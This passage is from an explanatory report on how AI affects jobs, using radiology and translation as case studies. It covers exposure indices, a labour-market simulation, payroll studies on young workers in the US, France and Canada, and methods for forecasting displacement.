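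The American result comes closest to what people usually take exposure to mean, but its cause is disputed. Steele and Cruz describe a 2026 study of job advertisements and hiring in four countries, which found that remote work explained the fall in entry-level employment better than AI did. Training a beginner is harder when colleagues work from home. Jobs that people can do remotely are often the same jobs that generative AI can do (the correlation in that study was 0.7), so an exposure index can easily pick up the effect of remote work.

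The scores may predict where employers will use AI better than they predict who will lose work. In American job advertisements from 2010 to 2018, the earlier index by Felten and colleagues was somewhat better than two others at predicting which firms would advertise more AI-related jobs. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues conclude that it remains unclear whether exposure is good or bad for workers. Radiology fits that conclusion well, since it has most of the FDA-approved AI devices and radiologists' pay has gone up.

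### A simulation that includes demand

*Displacement Is Endogenous* (Fofanah, 2026) simulates a labour market in which AI systems apply for the same jobs as people. The market has 300 people and 25 firms, each starting with eight positions. People take time to find openings, while every AI system without a job applies to five firms each period. Firms hire the cheapest applicant who is good enough.

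In the main version of the model, an AI system costs 70 percent of the human wage, and wages never change. A firm replaces a person with AI if the saving over 12 periods exceeds the cost of firing. With the human wage set at 1, the saving is 0.3 × 12 = 3.6 and firing costs 2, so the firm replaces the person.

Demand comes in through the income a firm gets from one more position. For a firm with n positions, this is

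1.2 × (8/n)^(1/e)

where e is the elasticity of demand for the firm's product. The income falls as the firm grows, because it has to cut its price to sell more. Suppose a firm doubles in size, from 8 positions to 16. With an elasticity of 1.5, the last position brings in 0.76, which covers an AI system at 0.7 but not a person at 1. With an elasticity of 4, it brings in 1.01, just enough to pay a person.

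The table compares runs with and without AI, averaged over 30 repetitions.

| Elasticity of demand | Rise in unemployment (percentage points) | Fewer people employed | Positions without AI | Positions with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 7.2 | 21.6 | 245 | 291 |
| 2 | 4.1 | 12.2 | 250 | 312 |
| 4 | 0.7 | 2.2 | 263 | 349 |
| 8 | 0.3 | 0.8 | 277 | 367 |

AI holds about a third of the jobs in every row. When demand is elastic, most of those jobs are new, so few people lose theirs. Fofanah also ran a version in which firms could not add positions, and unemployment rose by 23.7 points. We would predict roughly the same increase from an exposure score if we assumed that every job AI takes is one a person loses. At an elasticity of 2, letting firms add positions removed about five sixths of that increase.

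Unemployment also rose less when AI was cheaper. At an elasticity of 2, it rose by 4.1 points when AI cost 70 percent of the human wage and by 9.2 points when AI cost the same as a person. At equal cost, firms had no reason to fire anyone but little reason to expand, and AI still took many of the openings because it kept applying. Unemployment still rose by 8.5 points when AI's applications were cut from five per period to one.

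The result about price doesn't hold for translation, where software costs almost nothing and translators still lost work. In the simulation, only firms can use AI, and a person can apply for every position that AI helps create. But when a hotel uses software to translate its own guest reviews, it creates no position for anyone. Radiology differs from the simulation in another way, because American payment rules keep AI from filling the radiologist's position. AI can do some of a radiologist's tasks, but the simulation represents only whole jobs.

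Fofanah presents the results as a mechanism and says they do not quantify effects in real markets, so the 7.2 and 0.7 points are not estimates of what AI will do to unemployment. Even without AI, about 28 percent of the simulated people are out of work in the main version. Wages are fixed, so they cannot rise as American radiologists' pay did. All 25 firms can also expand without taking customers from one another, which makes growth easier for them than for competing hospitals.

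The simulation also works only for elasticities above 1, and the preferred estimates for insured patients' scans are far lower.

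## What can job and pay data tell forecasters as AI advances?

Rising employment and pay are weak evidence about what AI can do. Employers keep hiring specialists when AI makes them more useful, but also when the law stops AI from replacing them. Prices per task, the hiring of beginners and the share of work that no person checks tend to change earlier than total employment, though each can also mislead.

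### What a decade of growth proves

Suppose a forecaster thinks two explanations are equally likely: AI complements radiologists, or AI could replace them but law and scarcity prevent it. If AI complements them, the number of radiologists has a 90 percent chance of rising over the next ten years. If law and scarcity protect them, the chance is still 80 percent, because an ageing population needs more scans and a physician has to sign the reports.

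The number then rises. By Bayes' rule, the probability that AI complements radiologists is now

(0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.8) = 0.53

Ten years of growth have raised the forecaster's probability of complementarity from 50 to 53 percent. A fall would have been more informative. It would have lowered that probability to 33 percent, because a fall had a 10 percent chance under complementarity and a 20 percent chance under the other explanation.

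The percentages are invented, but the result depends only on their ratio. If both explanations predicted the rise almost equally well, it doesn't matter how large or surprising it was. Counting each year as new evidence doesn't help much either. Ten independent annual rises with the same ratio would bring the forecaster's estimate to 76 percent, but the years aren't independent, because the payment rule that protected radiologists in 2017 was still protecting them in 2018.

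A forecaster learns more from an event that would affect jobs differently under complementarity than under legal protection. Suppose a state lets software clear normal mammograms on its own, and three years later its breast radiologists are as busy as before. If that outcome had a 70 percent chance under complementarity and a 20 percent chance under legal protection, a forecaster who had thought the two explanations equally likely should raise the probability of complementarity from 50 to 78 percent.

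### Why a trend can rise until shortly before it falls

Demand can grow for years and then drop quickly. In the inflection-point model of freelancers, for example, their market eventually shrinks faster than their costs. Something similar could happen in radiology if the rules changed. Suppose the number of scans grows by 5 percent a year, while software cuts the reading time per scan by 2 percent a year. Total reading hours grow by 2.9 percent a year and are 22 percent higher after seven years.

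In the eighth year, a new rule lets software report 40 percent of scans alone, and all hospitals adopt it. Reading hours fall to 25 percent below where they started. At the old growth rate, it would take about 18 years to make up for that change. Someone who extended the seven-year trend would have missed the drop, even if the software had been good enough for most of that time. Real hospitals would switch more slowly, which would give forecasters some warning.

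Headcount also changes slowly because most people in a profession entered it long ago. Take a profession of 1,000 people with 30-year careers, which needs about 33 new members a year to stay the same size. If employers halve their hiring of beginners, the profession shrinks by only 1.7 percent a year. After five years it is 8 percent smaller. A forecaster could blame that decline on a weak economy, even though a newcomer's chance of getting in has halved.

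### Signals and how late they arrive

The table compares what a forecaster should expect in three situations: AI complements the specialist, AI could replace the specialist but rules or scarcity prevent it, and AI is close to displacing the specialist. The comparison applies when demand for the service is growing for reasons other than AI, as it is in radiology.

| Signal | AI complements | Protected from AI | Displacement is near | Delay in the data |
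|---|---|---|---|---|
| Headcount | Up, as far as training allows | Up or flat | Up or flat, then down | Weeks for payroll records, often a year or more for official counts |
| Pay | Up | Up | Falls first for freelancers and routine work | Up to a year or so |
| Vacancies | More, and hard to fill | More, and hard to fill | Fewer new posts, but retirements can leave gaps | Days for job advertisements |
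| Output per head | Up | Nearly flat if a person must do every task in full | Up sharply while hiring slows | Often more than a year |
| Price per task | Down, with volume up by more | Set by officials or insurers | Down fast | Immediate for freelancers, years for official fees |
| Trainee and junior hiring | Up | Steady, up to the limit on places | Down before total headcount | Weeks to months |
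| Share of work with no human review | Low, or rising while referrals also rise | Near zero, even if software does well in trials | Rising every year | Occasional surveys |
| Rule changes | Little effect on jobs | Jobs fall after the rule goes | More exceptions to human review | Usually public before they take effect |

Headcount, pay and vacancies look almost the same in the first two situations, so forecasters can't use them to distinguish a useful specialist from one who is merely protected. Output per head and the effect of a rule change are better evidence. There can be vacancies even during a collapse, as there were for cytotechnologists.

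The most useful signal also depends on how people enter the occupation. If training places are capped, as in radiology, changes in demand affect pay more than headcount. Where employers can hire freely, they tend to respond by changing how many beginners they take on. Freelancers renegotiate for each job, so their rates can fall within months.

### The signals in radiology and translation

American radiology currently fits the "protected" column best. Headcount, pay and vacancies are up, exams per radiologist are nearly flat, and software reads almost no exams without a physician. But we would see the same pattern if AI could not yet replace radiologists and hospitals had hardly used it. Forecasters need trials of software working alone to tell whether this or legal protection explains the data.

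Regulation is the only signal that has begun to shift towards displacing radiologists. Europe now allows Vara's software to report clearly normal mammograms alone, and the head of New York's public hospitals wants permission to use AI in the same way. The 2026 fall in applications to American radiology training programmes is harder to interpret, because it may reflect students' fears about AI rather than hospitals' need for radiologists.

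In translation, headcount has twice been a misleading guide to demand. Employment of American translators stalled after 2011, but a forecaster who then expected a decline would have been wrong until 2019. After ChatGPT came out, headcount stayed about level even though the number of online projects fell, agencies' rates dropped, and some buyers stopped paying for human review.

Price per task and the share of work done without human review were therefore better guides than headcount. But it's easy to pick the right signals once we know what happened. A fairer test would be to choose signals now for fields such as accounting and law, and check them in five years.

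### Young workers in exposed jobs

The most detailed evidence on junior hiring comes from *Canaries in the Coal Mine* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026). It uses records from the payroll company ADP, covering between 3.5 and 5 million American employees a month at firms that stayed in the data from January 2021 to June 2026. The researchers sorted occupations into five groups by exposure to AI, mainly using ratings by Eloundou and colleagues.

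Between November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, and June 2026, employment of people aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11 percent in the two groups of jobs most exposed to AI and grew by about 10 percent in the other three. Young workers' employment in the exposed jobs was 19 percent lower than if it had kept pace with the other groups (0.89 / 1.10 = 0.81). By the same measure, the gap was 15 percent in July 2025. Experienced workers had no comparable gap.

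A forecaster watching total employment would have seen little of the gap for young workers. Total employment rose by 6 percent across the sample and by 4 percent even in the most exposed group. The gap came from reduced hiring, since the rate at which young workers in exposed occupations left or lost their jobs also fell. Base pay hardly reacted, though the figures exclude bonuses.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that young people's employment fell most in occupations where people use the chatbot Claude to do tasks for them. Their employment growth was about 10 percentage points lower for each standard deviation increase in this kind of use. The study found no such fall in occupations where people use Claude to help with their own work, and employment of workers over 40 grew slightly faster there. This fits the distinction between substitutes and complements, although conversations with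 one chatbot are a rough guide to what employers do.

Young people's employment grew 17.9 points less in the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI than in the least exposed fifth, before any adjustment, but the cause remains uncertain. Adjusting for remote work, given as the cause of the loss of entry-level jobs in another study, reduces the difference only to 15.2 points. Adjusting for education reduces it to 9.1. Adjusting for both, along with interest rates, leaves a difference of 8.0 points, with a margin of error that runs from 19 points less growth to 3 points more.

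It is hard to know whether estimates of AI's effect should adjust for education. The adjustment is right if graduates had trouble finding work for reasons unrelated to AI. But if AI mainly does work that graduates used to do, adjusting for education removes part of its real effect. Jobs exposed to AI and unexposed jobs had also followed different paths during the pandemic, and national surveys show a smaller gap than the ADP data.

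In a shorter account of the results, *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (2026), the three researchers say they don't know whether the gap will widen, stabilize or reverse. They now update their main figures every month, much faster than most official statistics, but a forecaster still has to allow for how ADP's clients differ from the whole economy.

### France and Canada

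French data show a similar fall in hiring. *Generative AI*, a study by Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues published by the Banque de France in October 2026, compared occupations by their exposure to generative AI, meaning how easily it could do or assist with their tasks. Between November 2022 and March 2026, hiring of 21- to 29-year-olds on permanent contracts fell by 28 percent in the most exposed occupations and by 7.5 percent in the least exposed, according to Le Monde Informatique's *IA générative*. Translators and interpreters were among the most exposed.

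The number of young people leaving permanent jobs also fell, by 23 percent in the most exposed occupations and 6 percent in the least exposed. Suppose a company had 100 young employees, and each year it hired 20 and lost 20. If its hiring falls by 28 percent and its departures by 23 percent, it now hires 14.4 and loses 15.4. Its young workforce shrinks by one person a year, but applicants have 28 percent fewer openings to compete for. This is consistent with Bergeaud and colleagues' finding that total employment did not differ significantly between firms that use AI intensively and other firms.

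By contrast, a study by Canada's statistics agency in November 2026 found little evidence that AI was to blame for the decline in youth hiring, as MoneySense's *Little evidence AI is to blame for decline in youth hiring* reports. According to Head Topics' *StatCan study finds little evidence AI is driving youth hiring decline* (2026), hiring also fell in jobs with little exposure to AI. That alone doesn't rule out an effect, because French hiring fell in the least exposed jobs too. The test is whether hiring fell further in the exposed jobs.

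Other Canadian evidence is mixed. An earlier Statistics Canada study, *Canadian employment trends in the era of generative artificial intelligence* (2026), found that employment generally grew between November 2022 and December 2025, regardless of an occupation's exposure to AI. The Bank of Canada found that unemployed people have had more trouble getting work in highly exposed occupations since 2019. The rate at which people lose or leave their jobs has stayed about the same in exposed and unexposed occupations. Because the comparison starts three years before ChatGPT's release, generative AI can't explain all of the change.

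A weak economy produces much the same pattern, since employers usually stop hiring before they dismiss people. The Canadian research centre CSLS (2026) found that youth unemployment is much more sensitive to the business cycle than unemployment among people in their main working years. But it found that the slowdown could not fully explain why teenagers' job prospects had worsened since mid-2024. As in the American data, young Canadians had fewer job openings but not much lower wages.

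Many firms have also had little time to change how they work. In a Banque de France survey of some 7,000 firms, 67 percent of those with at least 20 employees said they used generative AI (Genre and Parpais 2026). Only 31 percent of these users had seen productivity gains, or about 21 percent of all firms of that size. The French Treasury's *Artificial Intelligence and Its Effects on Employment* (DG Trésor, June 2026) concluded that it was too early to determine AI's total effect on employment.

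The French firms expected AI to reduce employment moderately over the next three years but did not expect to cut their prices significantly. If they are right, the Jevons effect will be weak in those firms, because customers will have little reason to buy more. Better quality or faster service could still attract customers, and competition may force prices down later.

None of these studies provides much evidence about radiologists. At 25, a future American radiologist is usually still in medical school, and the number of training posts depends heavily on hospital budgets and public funding. A forecaster who applied the 19 percent gap to radiology would be using data from jobs that people enter very differently.

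### Do beginners lose the work they learn on?

AI may preserve an occupation but remove the entry-level work that leads into it. O'Donnell and Jones suggest this in their article on Bay Area hospitals, arguing that if AI keeps absorbing routine work, young people will need training long before their first job. But they give no figures on how much of this work AI has taken over. Their example is radiologic technologists, and employers in the region made only about one hire for every four job postings in the past year. The problem there looks more like a shortage of applicants than a shortage of entry-level work.

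American payroll data offer some indirect support. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that young people's employment fell in occupations that rely on codified knowledge, which can be learned from textbooks and written procedures. Experienced workers did better in occupations that rely on tacit knowledge, which people gain through practice. A company that uses AI for the textbook part of a job may therefore have less reason to hire beginners, although it will still need experienced people in ten years.

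In radiology, the worry is more about the quality of training than the number of trainees. *Training Radiologists in the Age of AI* (Wu, 2026) uses the term "never-skilling" for what happens if trainees rely on software before they have learned to read images themselves. Experienced radiologists have seen thousands of normal and abnormal scans and may notice when the software is wrong, but trainees who always see its answer first may never learn to spot its errors.

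Wu suggests that trainees interpret each image before seeing the software's assessment, and then compare the two. This would use up some of the time that AI could save training hospitals. Nobody yet knows how common never-skilling will be, and Beger and colleagues call it an open question whether it will occur across a whole specialty. AI could also improve training, for example by finding patterns in a trainee's mistakes across thousands of cases.

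If employers train too few beginners, experienced specialists' pay could rise even while demand for the occupation is flat or falling. To distinguish this from rising demand, a forecaster would have to look at total hours worked and the hiring of beginners as well as average pay.

### Is radiology a guide to other jobs?

People who expect institutions to slow AI down can point to radiology. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan accept that AI is transformative and will keep improving quickly. But they argue that the pace of its effects will depend more on how people and organizations change than on what the technology can do. They also see a growing gap between how well AI performs on tasks with checkable answers and how well it performs on open-ended ones.

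Works in Progress draws the similar but more limited lesson from radiology that AI won't necessarily dominate every field in its first years, at least until it overcomes obstacles such as regulation, insurance and the many other tasks in a job. The French survey gives this view some support outside medicine. Two thirds of the firms could use generative AI without a licence or a change in the law, but most of the users had not become more productive.

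*Radiology Automation Does Not Generalize to Other Jobs*, a 2025 post on the forum LessWrong, argues the opposite. It lists three protections that most workers lack: patients can't legally use AI in place of a radiologist, medical providers can't bill for an AI radiologist, and malpractice insurance doesn't cover one. If these protections explain why radiologists kept their jobs, their experience over the decade is weak evidence that workers whose customers may use AI freely will keep theirs.

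The post examined ten randomly chosen AI radiology products and found none that patients could legally use by themselves. Only one had a billing code, and providers could use it only alongside human work. The sample is small enough that it would include no patient-usable products about 6 percent of the time even if a quarter of all such products were open to patients. Patients are also unlikely to replace radiologists by using AI themselves, since they still need a hospital's scanner. The billing and insurance rules matter more because they affect hospitals.

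The three protections have exceptions. Only some insurers have a blanket exclusion for AI, according to the post, and American clinics already bill for eye exams that software reads on its own. Medical rules can change for a particular test, so even radiologists can't assume that the protection is permanent.

One reader replied that many other jobs are protected too. Law or custom requires a human in some of them, and managers may not want to lose their subordinates, because a large team brings prestige and helps justify their pay. After also excluding jobs that can't be automated without better robots, the reader expected few occupations to be at risk, but had not calculated how many. If the reader is right, radiology is a better guide to other jobs than the post claims.

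The two sides agree that something other than the software's accuracy kept radiologists employed, but they disagree about how many occupations have similar protection and how long it will last. The example of translation supports the LessWrong post on this point, because each customer could switch to software without asking a regulator, insurer or colleague. Radiology is probably a better guide to jobs inside large organizations, where someone has to approve the software, redesign the work and accept responsibility for mistakes.

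### Forecasts of broad automation

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026) asked when AI would outperform professionals at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation. Assuming this happens this century, the median forecast was 2050 among AI experts and 2047 among superforecasters, who are people with unusually good records of predicting events.

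The milestone is AI doing better in every such occupation, not mass unemployment. The last occupation AI surpasses determines the date, so translators could lose most of their work decades earlier. Doctors could keep their jobs after the milestone if the law still required their signature. The medians are also conditional on AI reaching the milestone this century. Someone who gives a 10 percent chance that it won't and has a conditional median of 2050 thinks there is only a 45 percent chance of reaching it by then.

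Experts can agree on how AI will change radiologists' work and still disagree on how many radiologists there will be. For the paper by Beger and colleagues, two radiologists and a health technology executive each wrote a job description for a radiologist in 2035. All three expected AI to do much more of the routine reading and radiologists to remain accountable for the results. But Korchi expected the profession to grow with demand for imaging, while Beger expected it to shrink because each radiologist would do more work.

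Agten expected radiology to split into a small group of highly paid experts, a group that performs hands-on procedures, and a large group that checks AI reports remotely for little more than a trainee's pay. Average pay would hide much of this split. Suppose 30 percent of radiologists earned $1 million a year, 30 percent earned $600,000 and 40 percent earned $100,000. The average would be $520,000, only 9 percent below today's $571,000, even though 40 percent of radiologists would have lost most of their income.

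### Splitting a forecast into four parts

A forecast about jobs is easier to check if it separates capability, permission, adoption and demand. The forecaster estimates the chance that AI can do the work well enough, then the chance that law, payment rules and insurers allow it, then the chance that employers or customers use it widely, and finally the chance that demand for the work grows too little to replace the lost hours. Each estimate assumes the earlier conditions hold, so multiplying them gives the chance that demand for the specialist falls by this route.

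The percentages below are invented to show how the method works for a forecast to 2035.

| Part of the forecast | Radiologists reading American screening mammograms | Translators of business web pages |
|---|---|---|
| AI is good enough to work alone | 80% | 90% |
| Rules allow it | 40% | 100% |
| Employers or customers use it widely | 50% | 90% |
| Demand grows too little to make up for it | 80% | 80% |
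| All four | 13% | 65% |

Splitting the forecast into separate estimates shows which news should change it most. If a trial proved that software could read mammograms alone, the first estimate for radiologists would rise to 100 percent, but the total only from 13 to 16 percent. If the rules changed to allow this instead, the total would rise to 32 percent. For translators, permission is already certain, so a forecaster should watch what customers buy.

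The parts can also influence each other. A convincing trial would make regulators more likely to allow the software, so the forecaster should then raise the estimate for permission too. Insurers might refuse cover after one serious accident, even if the software was more accurate than radiologists on average.

The same approach can estimate how much demand will change. Suppose a forecaster expects 40 percent more scans by 2035, with people reading 70 percent of them and spending 15 percent less time per scan. Reading hours would then fall by 17 percent (1.4 × 0.7 × 0.85 = 0.83). If people still had to read every scan, hours would rise by 19 percent. A student deciding whether to become a radiologist therefore needs to know more than how much imaging is expected to grow.

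Forecasters can score these parts separately if they word them precisely. If the question is "Will AI replace radiologists by 2035?", people could still dispute the answer afterwards. Three narrower questions would be easier to settle: whether Medicare will pay for a mammogram that no physician has read, what share of American mammograms software will report alone, and how many radiologist hours hospitals will buy, including overtime and outside readers. Hinton's 2016 forecast combined all these questions, so he and his critics can still disagree about how wrong it was.
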